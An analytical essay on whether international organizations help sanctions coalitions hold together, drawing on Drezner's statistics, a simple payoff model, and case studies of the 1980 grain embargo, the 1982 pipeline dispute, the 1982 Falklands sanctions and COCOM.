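An organization gives the weakest backing when it *condones* sanctions, declaring them justified without asking anyone to join. Members that want sanctions can cite its approval, and the others can go on trading with the target. When it *calls* for sanctions, it asks all its members to act. A government that ignores the call breaks no rule, though it may have to explain itself. A *binding mandate* obliges members to impose the sanctions, so a member that keeps trading with the target is in breach. Finally, an organization can *administer*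 the sanctions, with staff who inspect cargoes, rule on exemptions or handle compensation.

A mandate doesn't guarantee that anyone will check whether members obey it. In May 1992 the UN Security Council imposed a full trade embargo on Yugoslavia over Serbia's part in the region's ethnic conflict. The embargo was binding from the start but had much less administrative support in its first months, and after six months the Council acknowledged that it was not working. Stronger enforcement followed, including customs inspectors in Macedonia, a maritime exclusion zone and a freeze on Serbia's financial assets.

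Drezner's yes-or-no variable cannot capture such a change, and it is unclear what counts as a yes. In his text, he writes that the variable marks episodes in which an organization "called for or enforced" sanctions, but in his list of variables, he writes that the organization "mandates or officially condones" them. An episode in which an organization merely condoned sanctions would count under the second definition but not the first.

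Some of this backing seems to have achieved very little, judging by his cost figures. In episodes where an organization gave its support but no other states cooperated, the target lost an average of 0.1 percent of its national product. Where an organization's support came with significant cooperation, the average loss was 3.73 percent.

Averaging over such different cases can mislead. Suppose that 12 of his 24 backed episodes had a binding mandate, which raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and the other 12 had only an approving resolution, which made no difference. A study that used a single variable for both kinds of backing would put the effect at 20 points. That estimate is wrong for both groups, and a leading sender that relied on it might settle for a resolution that has no effect.

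### Whose behaviour changes

Drezner's account contains five mechanisms, which act on different people. One of them, *reassurance*, affects what partners believe about each other. Governments that meet regularly in an organization can tell each other they are holding firm, and each knows the others have heard the same assurances.

Reassurance should also affect the target, which gains less by waiting if it expects the coalition to last. Drezner illustrates this with a military case, NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999. The United States relied on NATO's approval because it might have failed to get the Security Council's. The alliance held together despite domestic pressure on the Greek and Italian governments to pull out. A senior Yugoslav official said his government had never expected NATO to stay united for ten weeks and would otherwise have given in sooner. So NATO's backing may have helped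 keep the members together, but it did not convince the Yugoslav government in advance that they would stay united.

*Information about cheating* mainly affects firms, and governments that ignore their firms' violations. Thousands of firms may be able to profit from sanctions busting, so inspectors can't stop all of it, but they can make it riskier and more expensive. Drezner notes that weak states will accept inspections by an international organization, but would regard the same inspections by a single great power as a violation of their sovereignty.

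The results have been modest. Even with tighter enforcement, oil and other strategic goods kept reaching Serbia, and by one report more than a thousand loaded trucks passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. In Drezner's regression on 110 episodes, broader cooperation did the target more economic damage, but an organization's backing did not significantly add to this effect (t = 0.18). He concludes that sanctions busting was never a large enough problem for organizations to make much difference. Another possible explanation is that few of the organizations had inspectors, which his variable does not record.

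*Compensation* is aimed at the partners with the most to lose, often states on the target's borders. Drezner cites the payments to Turkey and Jordan during the Iraq embargo as an example of an organization channelling money to wavering partners. The money still has to come from governments, but an organization can collect it from several of them, so that a border state doesn't have to rely on one donor's promise.

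*Political cover* helps a government resist domestic groups that want to keep trading. Drezner expects their pressure to grow over time. Exporters complain from the start, and if the target doesn't change its behaviour, they can also argue that the sanctions have failed. A government that has accepted an organization's mandate can answer that the decision is no longer its own.

Drezner's example is Japan during the 1993–94 dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme. Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because Japanese political parties had embarrassing financial links to the General Association of Korean Residents in Japan, a group aligned with North Korea. Drezner quotes Jennifer Lind, who argued that confronting this group would hurt Japanese politicians far less than affronting the UN would. Her argument was never tested because the 1994 nuclear agreement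 came first. The case shows that Japan wanted UN backing as political cover, but it doesn't show that this backing would have kept Japan in a coalition.

The last mechanism is *damage to the organization*. A government that leaves an ad hoc coalition weakens one set of sanctions, but a government that defies an organization's mandate also weakens the organization, which it may need for other purposes, and harms its own reputation there. This happens even if nobody punishes the government. Drezner doubts that coalitions can credibly threaten defectors with further sanctions, because once a partner has left, the others would only hurt themselves by cutting trade with it too. The mechanism works only on members that value the organization, and only if their defection would noticeably harm it.

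### What the mechanisms are worth in the two-supplier example

In the invented market, a partner gets 1,500 a round under the joint embargo, 2,325 if it alone trades, 300 if it alone sanctions, and 900 if both trade. It stays in the embargo if it weights next round's payoff at least 0.58 times as heavily as this round's. Most of the mechanisms move this threshold by changing one of the payoffs or the time the other state takes to react.

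| Change to the example | Calculation | Weight needed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2,325 − 1,500) / (2,325 − 900) | 0.58 |
| Leaving costs the partner 400, once | (1,925 − 1,500) / (1,925 − 900) | 0.41 |
| The partner is paid 300 in every round it stays | (2,325 − 1,800) / (2,325 − 900) | 0.37 |
| The government counts its exporters' profits at 80 percent | (1,920 − 1,500) / (1,920 − 720) | 0.35 |
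| The other state notices cheating after two rounds, not one | √(825 / 1,425) | 0.76 |

The sizes of these changes are arbitrary, so we can't use the table to tell which mechanism is strongest. The table does show that moderate changes can matter a good deal. A government with a weight of 0.5 would leave the original embargo, but any one of the three changes that lower the threshold would keep it in.

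The one-off cost of 400 could represent the embarrassment of breaking a commitment made in front of other members. If it deters partners from leaving, nobody ever incurs it. The payment of 300 is due every round, and for a donor with a weight of 0.9, a permanent promise of that size costs 3,000 in today's terms. The table assumes that the partner gets nothing in the round in which it leaves. If the money arrives at the start of each round, the partner can take it and then leave, which raises the threshold from 0.37 to 0.48. Partners may not trust the leading sender to pay at the end of the round, so both sides could gain if an organization held the money until then.

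Damage to the organization tends to be gradual. Suppose that a partner that leaves loses 100 in every round from then on, because the organization is less useful to it. The threshold then falls only to 0.51. The loss adds up to 1,000 for a patient government with a weight of 0.9, much more than a single penalty of 400, but only to 200 for a government with a weight of 0.5. Gradual damage is therefore a poor deterrent for short-sighted governments, which are the most likely to leave.

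In the model, political cover makes the government give less weight to its exporters' profits. At a weight of 80 percent, the government's payoff from trading alone falls from 2,325, of which 2,025 is profit, to 1,920. If the exporters' influence instead grew until their profits counted at 120 percent, the threshold would rise to 0.75. A mandate that only stopped this growth would still be valuable, though researchers would see no change in the government's policy.

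When detection is slower, the defector collects 2,325 twice before the other state responds, so the square of the weight, rather than the weight itself, must reach 0.58. This raises the threshold for the weight to 0.76. An organization that halves the delay brings it back to 0.58, about as big an improvement as the penalty of 400 achieves. Faster detection helps only against hidden cheating, since everyone notices a government that leaves openly.

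Reassurance changes the odds that a partner assigns to the payoffs, but not the payoffs themselves. Suppose a partner with a weight of 0.9 expects the other state to leave eventually. If it would get enough warning to resume trade at the same time, it stays as long as it thinks the chance of the other state leaving is under about 36 percent a year. If the other state could leave without warning, the partner would spend a round sanctioning alone for 300, and the limit drops to about 22 percent. A forum where governments had to announce their plans would therefore help keep partners in the coalition even if it made none of them more committed.

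Fearon attributes a further idea to earlier theorists, that institutions raise the weight itself by making dealings between states more regular.

### The realist objection

This reasoning holds only if the institution has some effect of its own. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' power and their fear of one another, doubt that it does. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power, and that institutions have no independent effect on what states do. He accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he sees it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and mainly credits the balance of power in Europe.

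Applied to sanctions, the argument would be that the Security Council ordered the embargo on Iraq because its most powerful members already wanted one. Their agreement would explain both the mandate and the size of the coalition, and much the same states would have imposed similar sanctions without the mandate.

Some of the evidence fits this view. If organizations acted on their own principles, they should be more willing to back sanctions against a state that has violated another's sovereignty. Drezner found no significant link between the two in his regression (t = 0.71), although a simple comparison came close to significance (p = .066). Organizations backed sanctions in so few episodes that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

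Mearsheimer wants evidence of cases where cheating, or the fear of it, would have prevented cooperation without an institution. He examines Martin's study of the 1982 Falklands conflict, by her own account her strongest case. Members of the European Community (EC) kept up their sanctions on Argentina after the fighting began, and in return Britain made concessions on the EC's budget and farm policy. He objects that fear of cheating was not the obstacle, and that the deal was easy because it threatened no one's core interests. He also thinks Britain could have made the deal without the EC, since the United States helped Britain without being a member.

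Martin answered the following year in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, written with Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions. Keohane and Martin (1995) agree that institutions are rooted in power and interests, but claim that an institution still makes a difference when power and interests are held constant. They also ask why governments would put money and prestige into organizations that change nothing. This is a weaker objection to realism than it looks, because governments might do so to please their voters, as Keohane and Martin suggest a realist could reply.

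Keohane and Martin reply that in the Falklands case the EC mattered mostly because it allowed Britain to link the sanctions to budget contributions, a link that would not otherwise have existed. Martin also found that states used the EC to calm fears that others would profit from trade with Argentina. The deal was not easy, because there were public protests in some countries and challenges to sitting governments. Outside the EC, only the Commonwealth countries and the United States gave Britain significant support, and the United States waited until war had broken out. Japan at first refused to impose sanctions and later took only minor steps.

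The contrast with Japan is suggestive, but Britain's neighbours had other reasons to help that Japan lacked. And as Mearsheimer points out, Martin appeared to concede that Britain could have made a separate bargain with each member, though this would have taken much more negotiation. He thinks the extra negotiation is a small burden for rich democracies with permanent diplomats. He may be underestimating it, because Britain would have needed nine such bargains, and each government would have wanted to know what the other eight would do.

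Drezner's claim that his regressions oblige us to reject Mearsheimer's position "categorically" is too strong. If organizations tend to back coalitions whose members are already determined to maintain the sanctions, those coalitions would do better than others even if the backing added nothing, and his regressions don't directly measure that determination.

A better test would follow partners whose interests change after they join. Keohane and Martin accept that a perfect experiment is impossible, because institutions and their underlying conditions tend to change together, though not perfectly. They suggest looking for times when conditions changed quickly while an institution stayed much the same, or for similar changes in regions with different institutions. For sanctions, the change might be the election of a less patient government in a partner state.

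Suppose this happens in two partner states that have given up similar amounts of trade, one under a binding mandate and the other in an ad hoc coalition, and the weight each puts on the future falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If breaking the mandate carries a penalty of 400, the partner under the mandate needs a weight of only 0.41 to stay, so it does, while the ad hoc partner needs 0.58 and leaves. If the mandate merely recorded what its members wanted when they voted, both partners would leave at about the same time.

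Such well-matched pairs are probably rare, so cabinet records would also be useful. If they showed that a minister wanted to lift the sanctions but privately gave the mandate as the reason for keeping them, that would come close to the evidence Mearsheimer asked for.

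## Four embargoes of the Cold War years compared

British government files on the Falklands embargo of 1982 contain some evidence of what Britain's partners wanted as well as what they did. The embargo is easier to judge when compared with three others from the Cold War: the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union, the American campaign against a Soviet gas pipeline, and COCOM's controls on technology. The grain and pipeline coalitions were essentially ad hoc, whereas the European Community itself banned imports from Argentina, and COCOM was a standing committee of governments.

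Drezner uses the grain embargo to illustrate backsliding, and according to a short review by Diebold, the other three are among Martin's case studies. These cases can show how a theory might work in practice, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does because scholars did not pick them at random.

### Grain, 1980–81

In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter cut grain sales to the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. The United States still delivered the eight million tons a year it had promised in a 1975 agreement, but it withheld about 17 million tons more. This was a sacrifice in an election year, because American farmers lost their best foreign customer for the extra grain and the government spent heavily to support prices.

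No international organization called for the embargo. The UN General Assembly condemned the invasion, but the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions in the Security Council. The United States relied on a pledge instead. Eight days after Carter's announcement, representatives of Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. According to Drezner, all of them thought they would be better off if the Soviet Union were punished for the invasion. Argentina was the most reluctant, and went along because it believed the others wanted to take part.

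A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent more than the market price. The two-supplier model predicts a sizeable premium for a state that defects. Argentina's agriculture minister announced that his country would not participate in the embargo, and in April it signed an agreement guaranteeing its grain exports to the Soviet Union for five years. The agreement protected Argentina against the main risk of defecting, that the Americans would soon return to the market and win back the Soviet Union as a customer.

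Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist whom Drezner cites, thinks Argentina's success prompted the others to reconsider their pledges. The order of events fits this explanation, but Australian and Canadian farmers would have wanted the Soviet market even if Argentina had kept its word. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons of grain in 1980. Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

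Hufbauer and colleagues nevertheless give this campaign a fairly high cooperation score, so it counts as well supported in the statistics, although much of the support lasted only a few months.

### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

The Polish government declared martial law in December 1981. Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American companies from selling it oil and gas equipment. The ban mainly targeted a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply pipe and turbines for the pipeline, and their governments wanted the gas.

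Some American manufacturers lost large orders. Caterpillar, for example, lost sales of pipe-laying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. But Reagan had lifted the grain embargo only eight months earlier, and in the summer of 1982 his administration extended the grain agreement with the Soviet Union for another year. American officials argued that grain purchases used up Soviet foreign currency while the pipeline would earn it. The argument was coherent, but the policy let American farmers keep their Soviet customers while European engineering firms had to give up theirs.

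The campaign to stop the pipeline had very little institutional backing. NATO's foreign ministers agreed in January 1982 that the allies would try not to undermine one another's measures, but this did not commit any of them to stopping the pipeline. The European Community adopted some trade measures against the Soviet Union in March, but they did not cover the pipeline.

In June the United States tried to get its way by extending its export controls abroad. Such controls normally cover goods that leave the country imposing them. The new rules also covered the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Several European manufacturers built turbines to designs licensed from General Electric, and the United States told them not to deliver turbines made in Europe under contracts signed before the rules existed. Controls that reach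 abroad in this way are called *extraterritorial*. The foreign direct product rule now used for chips works in a similar way.

The European governments refused to accept this. France ordered its companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law that let ministers forbid British firms to obey foreign trade restrictions. West Germany and Italy also supported their manufacturers, and the equipment began to leave European ports. The United States then cut several of the companies off from American oil and gas technology.

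Martin argues that the effort failed because the Europeans did not believe the American threat of a trade war. That is plausible for a general trade war, but the United States did carry out its threats against individual companies, and their governments did not back down. By then the governments were defending their authority over their own firms as well as the contracts, so even a penalty they believed in could have been too small. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of COCOM with the present controls on China, describes extraterritorial controls as a source of political crises in America's alliances.

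Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied being party to any such agreement. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Britain banned Argentine imports, froze Argentine assets and sent a naval task force. Britain lost little trade through the sanctions. Chung (2003), in *Study on Sanctions of the European Community against Argentina*, puts trade between the two countries at about $290 million in 1980. British banks had more to lose, because they had lent Argentina some $5.8 billion. Britain's willingness to go to war left little doubt about its commitment, but the war later became its partners' main reason for wanting to leave the sanctions coalition.

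The Security Council demanded an Argentine withdrawal on 3 April in Resolution 502 but ordered no sanctions. According to Chung, Britain did not ask for more because the Soviet Union might have vetoed it and because another resolution might have limited Britain's freedom to act. Britain turned instead to the European Community, which bought about a quarter of Argentina's exports. The ten members agreed on an import ban within eight days, and it took effect on 16 April.

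The ban bound every member but cost them little. It exempted existing contracts, and Argentina mostly sold the Community meat and other farm products, which the Community already overproduced. According to Bagnall's *'An Expression of Our Solidarity with You'* (2016), West Germany took almost 30 percent of the Community's imports from Argentina, yet Argentina accounted for at most 0.5 percent of West German trade. Leather was an exception because, as Chung notes, halting imports would hurt shoemakers in Italy and Ireland, the two countries that later stopped applying the ban.

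Members set the ban to expire after a month because they expected American mediation to produce a settlement by then. Instead, Britain recaptured the island of South Georgia, and on 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing more than 300 people. Several members had regarded sanctions as a way to avoid a war and now doubted the case for renewing them. Neutral Ireland publicly called for an end to the embargo.

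*Falkland Islands (Renewal of Sanctions)*, a briefing paper from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office dated 14 May 1982, assessed the position of each of Britain's partners. Belgium was firmly on Britain's side, and France and West Germany would probably agree to renew. The Italian government was under pressure from business, the Socialists in its coalition and the large Italian community in Argentina. Officials feared that if a few governments refused, others that were willing to follow a consensus would refuse too.

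They had some reason to worry, since Italy and Ireland each found it easier to leave because the other was leaving too. A telegram from the British Embassy in Rome reported that Italy was very reluctant to renew unless refusing would leave it completely isolated, and that Ireland's attitude was therefore discouraging. When the foreign ministers met on 17 May, the Italian minister said he could not endorse an extension. The Irish minister kept saying he had to telephone Dublin, and after an adjournment he asked for the same exemption as Italy.

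In principle, the other members could have outvoted Italy and Ireland. A decision under the Community's trade rules needed 45 of 63 votes, so 19 could block it. Italy and Ireland had 13 between them, and 16 with Denmark, which objected to the legal basis of the ban. But Britain was then blocking an increase in farm prices under the Luxembourg compromise, a 1966 understanding that members would not outvote a government on a matter of vital national interest, so it could hardly ask them to outvote Ireland and Italy. The FCO advised British diplomats to let another member suggest a vote. Belgium and West Germany did so on 17 May, but Denmark stopped them on procedural grounds.

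The FCO's *Falklands* (1982), a telegram from the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, sets out what the ministers agreed after three and a half hours, a result the Dutch minister called a "monstrosity". Seven members would apply the ban on Argentine imports for another week, and Denmark would do so until it had passed equivalent national measures. Italy and Ireland would stop applying the ban but promised to do everything possible to keep Argentine goods out.

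A week later the Community renewed the ban with no end date, keeping the exemptions. Argentina's forces surrendered on 14 June. On 21 June the Community lifted the import ban despite British objections, though members kept their arms embargoes. Britain continued its sanctions alone. De Merlo (2024), in *The sanctions against Argentina in spring 1982*, concludes that the sanctions were not a key factor in how the conflict ended. This is hard to dispute, since British troops had retaken the islands.

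### Martin and Ludlow on why the Community held

Britain wanted to pay less into the common budget and was holding up the farm-price increase to get its way, while its partners wanted both disputes settled. In Martin's account, these issues became linked to the sanctions.

The FCO brief reported growing evidence of an informal link between support over the Falklands and the disputes about farm prices and the budget, and noted that the Irish prime minister, Charles Haughey, had linked them in a radio interview. Bagnall adds that Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, asked Britain to show the same solidarity over farm prices as it was receiving over the Falklands. British diplomats had made it easy for him to ask this by arguing that the Community's machinery for cooperation had produced its support.

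On 18 May, the day after the one-week renewal, seven members outvoted Britain on farm prices, ignoring the veto it claimed. Thatcher was furious but took no concrete action, which Chung attributes to the sanctions being due for renewal again within a week. On 24 May Britain reluctantly accepted a budget settlement and got its open-ended renewal. FCO officials had wanted a full month's extension partly to avoid having to ask for another during the budget talks, as Britain then had to do.

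In Martin's general theory, the leading sender uses issue linkage to bring in its partners, but here the partners used it against the leading sender. Chung, drawing on Martin, reports that Pym had threatened to take Britain out of the Community if the other members let the sanctions lapse or tied them to unrelated issues. The other members tied the sanctions to such issues anyway, and Britain stayed in the Community. The budget settlement can be seen as a side payment that Britain made under pressure.

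Writing as a historian of British and European diplomacy, Ludlow (2020), in *Solidarity, sanctions and misunderstanding*, largely credits Britain's huge diplomatic effort for the strong sanctions. He thinks they survived the fighting because the Community was flexible enough to exempt Italy and Ireland from the strictest measures, and the embargo was still working when the war ended. Martin finds the organization useful because it dealt with many other issues, whereas Ludlow stresses persuasion and letting members opt out of some measures.

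Flexibility seems to explain the week's extension better, while linkage seems to explain why the next renewal had no end date. In Pym's telegram on the 17 May meeting, the French minister argued strongly for renewal and Genscher endorsed everything he said. The telegram mentions no bargaining over farm prices or the budget, although the Italian minister remarked that this was not the only issue damaging the Community's image. Chung, however, writes that Britain's nine partners made it clear at the meeting that they wanted concessions in return for renewal. Pym may have left such demands out of a telegram that went to many embassies.

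Linkage did not bring back Italy or Ireland, because budget concessions could do little about Irish neutrality or Italy's ties to Argentina. Chung concludes from their departure that the Community's united front broke, whereas Ludlow says it weakened but held. They disagree partly over what counts as leaving. Parliament's official record, Hansard (1982), lists the two countries as not applying the renewed ban, yet both had promised to keep Argentine goods out. Trade figures would be a poor test of that promise, because the ban lasted only nine weeks and exempted older contracts.

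The files are also relevant to Mearsheimer's demand for proof that institutions change what governments do. Haughey told Thatcher he doubted that economic sanctions would work but said it was important to support collective Community action. This is close to the proof Mearsheimer demands, though Haughey had reason to sound loyal when writing to Thatcher. British officials also thought the Danish government might give way once it had fought hard enough to convince voters that the other governments had left it no choice. If they were right, the Community was giving the Danish government political cover.

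Other evidence is more favourable to Mearsheimer. Canada and New Zealand banned Argentine imports before the Community's ban took effect, and Norway followed three days after it. Norway belonged to neither the Community nor the Commonwealth, so it evidently didn't need an organization's mandate to help a NATO ally. The United States also put pressure on the Community's members. Two White House officials, Fontaine and Blair (1982), complained in an internal memorandum, *Pressure on the Argentines*, that the American ambassador had been lobbying Italy's governing parties to keep the sanctions. His efforts failed, but American pressure may have helped to keep other members in.

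### COCOM, 1949–94

COCOM lasted 45 years without a treaty. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and they called it a gentlemen's agreement. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each addition or removal needed every member's consent. A member that wanted to sell a listed item, such as a computer for a civilian airport, asked the others for an exception, and any of them could object. Each government then enforced the lists under its own laws.

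COCOM doesn't fit easily with the argument that public commitments hold coalitions together. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, COCOM stayed informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Voters who know little about a commitment can't easily punish a government for breaking it, so any audience costs COCOM created must have come mainly from the other members, who saw each exception request and could complain about lax enforcement.

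The United States bore more of the cost than its partners did, at least judging by the control lists. In 1954 COCOM controlled 474 items, and the United States controlled another 113 on its own. These extra controls may have shown commitment, but they also gave business to European competitors.

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* studies how the members built effective cooperation, and treats American leadership as central. His earlier article, *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), covers the first years. American officials wanted to use trade controls to weaken the whole Soviet economy. West European governments preferred a narrower embargo because they needed goods from the East, and those most exposed to Soviet attack worried about provoking one. Early in 1950 some officials in the Commerce and Defense Departments suggested coercing the allies if talks failed. The State Department opposed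 this, and its position became American policy.

Congress was less patient and passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries selling strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But the laws allowed exceptions, and the administration used them freely. It was visibly reluctant to carry out the threat, so the threat was probably not what kept the Europeans in the embargo. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, had more influence. It made a Soviet attack seem more likely, and West European governments became more willing to accept broad controls.

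By 1954 the fighting in Korea was over and Britain was pressing for shorter lists. COCOM cut its list from 474 items to 252. In return, according to *Trade as a strategic weapon*, the Americans got a tacit commitment to better enforcement. They also brought their own list broadly into line with COCOM's. American leadership here meant giving up controls the allies no longer supported so that the remaining ones would work better.

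American leadership weakened in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved. The United States became the biggest user of exceptions, so it could not easily object when other members asked for them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it stopped seeking exceptions for the Soviet Union and opposed those its allies sought.

Reagan then persuaded the allies to hold a ministerial-level COCOM meeting in January 1982, the first in 25 years. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, report that members reaffirmed the committee's aims at the meeting and began a full review of its lists. High-level meetings followed in 1983 and 1985, and the committee's secretariat got better technical support.

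The United States was also trying to widen the controls. In the 1970s its officials began shifting their attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them. An influential 1976 report to the Defense Department argued for controlling ordinary commercial computers, because their widespread use would better prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. This reasoning makes almost any modern product look strategic. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that growing lists made COCOM harder to enforce and gave members more reason to cheat.

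The best-known violation came to light in 1987. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which American investigators linked to quieter submarine propellers. Both countries belonged to COCOM, and neither had openly dropped its controls. This was sanctions busting by firms rather than backsliding by governments. COCOM had no inspectors who might have caught it earlier.

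Experts disagree about how much the controls achieved. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Soon after, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. But the Soviet economy was also bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain, so it might have lagged even without the embargo.

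COCOM closed in 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to Lipson (1999), its members had agreed in November 1993 to phase it out and replace it with a body concerned with the spread of weapons. They had argued about the lists for decades, but the coalition ended because its target had disappeared.

### How much the comparison can show

The two campaigns backed by an organization clearly kept their partners better than the grain and pipeline campaigns did, but the cases differ in several other ways that could also explain the difference.

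| Case | Institutional backing | Partners' stake | Leader's own costs | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | None, only a joint pledge | Higher prices for exporters that kept selling | High for farmers | 15 months |
| Pipeline | Almost none | Large contracts and a new gas supply | Real for some manufacturers, but grain sales continued | 11 months |
| Falklands | Binding Community ban | Small for most members | Little trade, then concessions on Community business | 9 weeks |
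| COCOM | Informal committee that agreed the lists | Lost sales, but a shared fear of Soviet power | Wider controls than its partners had | About 45 years |

The most serious problem for this comparison is that the partners' interests differed. Argentina could earn a premium by selling grain to the Soviet Union, whereas most Community members gave up very little by refusing Argentine beef. Holding the coalition together may therefore have been easier for the Community in the Falklands case. COCOM's members also lengthened and shortened their embargo lists as their fear of the Soviet Union rose and fell, even though the same committee was in place throughout.

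The length of a campaign only partly explains whether its coalition held. The Community's embargo lasted just nine weeks, and a longer war might well have broken it. But Argentina abandoned its grain pledge almost at once, while COCOM survived for decades. Coalitions also did not consistently hold better when the leader bore higher costs. The grain embargo was expensive for the United States and its partners still left, while Britain lost little trade and kept most of its partners. The pipeline case suggests that partners may care less about how much the leader loses than about whether it has spared its own favoured exports.

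Institutional backing is also not always available to a leader. The Soviet veto ruled out a UN mandate against the Soviet Union. Britain could turn to the Community because it was a member and its partners were already willing to help, so the comparison may overstate the organization's effect.

The closest comparison is between COCOM and the pipeline campaign in 1982. The leader, the target and most of the partners were the same, yet the allies were reviving COCOM while they defied the United States over the pipeline. It is therefore unlikely that they defied it simply because they distrusted Reagan or had stopped caring about Soviet power. But the two campaigns covered different goods. The allies broadly agreed that the Soviet Union should not have advanced military technology, but they wanted to buy its gas. The United States also negotiated COCOM's lists with them, whereas it announced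 the pipeline rules on its own.

In the Falklands case, all ten members of the organization were under the same rules, and those that left had the strongest domestic reasons to do so. A binding ban was therefore not enough to hold every member, but it may have affected how members left. Italy and Ireland had to ask for an exemption in front of the other members, and promised to keep Argentine goods out. By contrast, Argentina, which had only made a pledge, left the grain embargo with a five-year contract to supply the target.

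## Whether coalitions without an institution collapse

Drezner's main example of a collapsing coalition is the grain embargo. Because one case can't show how often coalitions collapse, he also tested his argument on campaigns from 1914 to 1990 in the Hufbauer-Schott-Elliott data. He concluded that a leading sender with partners but no institution wins smaller concessions than a sender acting alone.

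### Why a target would wait

If joining has a bandwagon effect, as Martin argues, a coalition can grow quickly even if few members care much about the dispute. Drezner argues that it can collapse in the same way. When one partner changes its mind, the rest have less reason to stay, and the leading sender may eventually prefer to back down rather than keep up sanctions alone. Drezner expects larger coalitions to face more of this danger, because a defector can earn more and each partner's contribution matters less.

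A target that expects a coalition to collapse can compare what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by giving in. Suppose sanctions by a leader acting alone cost the target 1 percent of its yearly income, and the leader has a 10 percent chance of giving up each year. The sanctions then last ten years on average and cost the target 10 percent of a year's income. Sanctions by an ad hoc coalition cost 3 percent a year, but the coalition has a 50 percent chance of collapsing each year, so they last two years on average and cost 6 percent. If giving in would cost the target the equivalent of 8 percent of a year's income, it concedes to the leader acting alone but waits out the coalition.

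Drezner's argument explains why a coalition does worse than a single state only if the leader gives up along with its partners. If the leader carried on alone, the target would expect to lose 6 percent and then another 10, so it would have more reason to concede than if the partners had never joined. In the grain case the leader did give up, but Reagan might have kept his campaign promise to lift the embargo even if every partner had stayed.

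Drezner also mentions that assembling an ad hoc coalition takes money and diplomatic effort and distracts the leader from its dispute with the target.

### Hard disputes, rigid demands and weak enforcement

Drezner compared this argument with two others that could explain the poor record of coalitions. One is that leaders look for partners in the disputes that both sides care about most. His example is the American sanctions on Iran, which began in January 1984 over terrorism and weapons programmes. The United States persuaded Japan and its NATO allies to withhold advanced military and nuclear technology, and in 1996 it threatened to penalise foreign firms that invested in Iranian energy. The sanctions hurt Iran considerably, but it did not change its foreign policy.

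Drezner rejected this explanation because he found no significant link between cooperation and territorial disputes, prior hostility or the length of the campaign. But his regression included another measure of expected conflict, whether the target moved away from the leader politically just before or during the sanctions. Cooperation tended to be greater when it did, though the link falls just short of the usual standard for significance (t = 1.93, where about 2 would do). He doesn't discuss this result. The link he found between cooperation and outside help for the target may also mean that coalitions form in harder disputes.

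The other rival explanation is that recruiting partners makes the leader's demands too rigid. A leader that has rallied governments behind a principle such as sovereignty can't easily trade part of it away. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two strategic islands. According to Drezner, the coalition had to refuse, whatever the offer's merits, because accepting would have violated the principle its members had agreed on. An organization could make compromise harder still, since its own standing may depend on the principle. But rigid demands do not always fail. The states that sanctioned South Africa did not negotiate with its government, and most sanctions stayed in place until every part of apartheid was gone.

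On this account, sanctions in disputes over sovereignty should attract more institutional backing and last longer. The link with backing was weak, and these sanctions were slightly shorter than others, though not significantly so (t = −0.50). Drezner did not test for dilution, in which partners get demands dropped or softened. Dilution is nearly the opposite problem, so we can learn little about it from these tests.

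That left enforcement, which can fail because firms evade the sanctions or because governments drop them. Ad hoc coalitions with significant cooperation cost the target an average of 3.27 percent of its national product, compared with 1.04 percent when the leader acted alone without backing and 3.73 percent for institutional coalitions. This suggests that evasion was not the main problem, because if it were, extra partners without an institution should have done the target little further harm.

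These cost estimates might miss smuggling, particularly in ad hoc coalitions. If so, the recorded costs should explain the concessions that ad hoc coalitions win less well. Drezner ran the regression separately for ad hoc coalitions and found that the recorded costs explained concessions at least as well there. The remaining explanation was backsliding. If it is right, ad hoc cooperation should also lead to smaller concessions than no cooperation at all.

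### The coefficients worked through

Drezner tested this on 110 episodes, few of which had institutional support. He scored the target's concessions from 0 (none) to 4 (complete acquiescence to a major demand). The score also depends on the size of the demand, so major concessions to a major demand score 3, as does complete acquiescence to a minor one.

He used an ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes. It adds up the features of each episode into a score, and a higher score makes a larger concession more likely. With C for cooperation (1 to 4) and I for institutional support (1 if present, 0 if not), the relevant part of the score is

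−0.594 C − 1.396 I + 0.915 (C × I)

The last term, the *interaction*, lets the effect of cooperation depend on whether an institution is involved. A leader acting alone without an institution has C = 1 and I = 0, so it scores −0.594. An ad hoc coalition with significant cooperation has C = 4 and scores −2.376, which is 1.78 lower. With an institution, the same level of cooperation scores −2.376 − 1.396 + 3.660 = −0.112, which is 0.48 higher than the leader acting alone.

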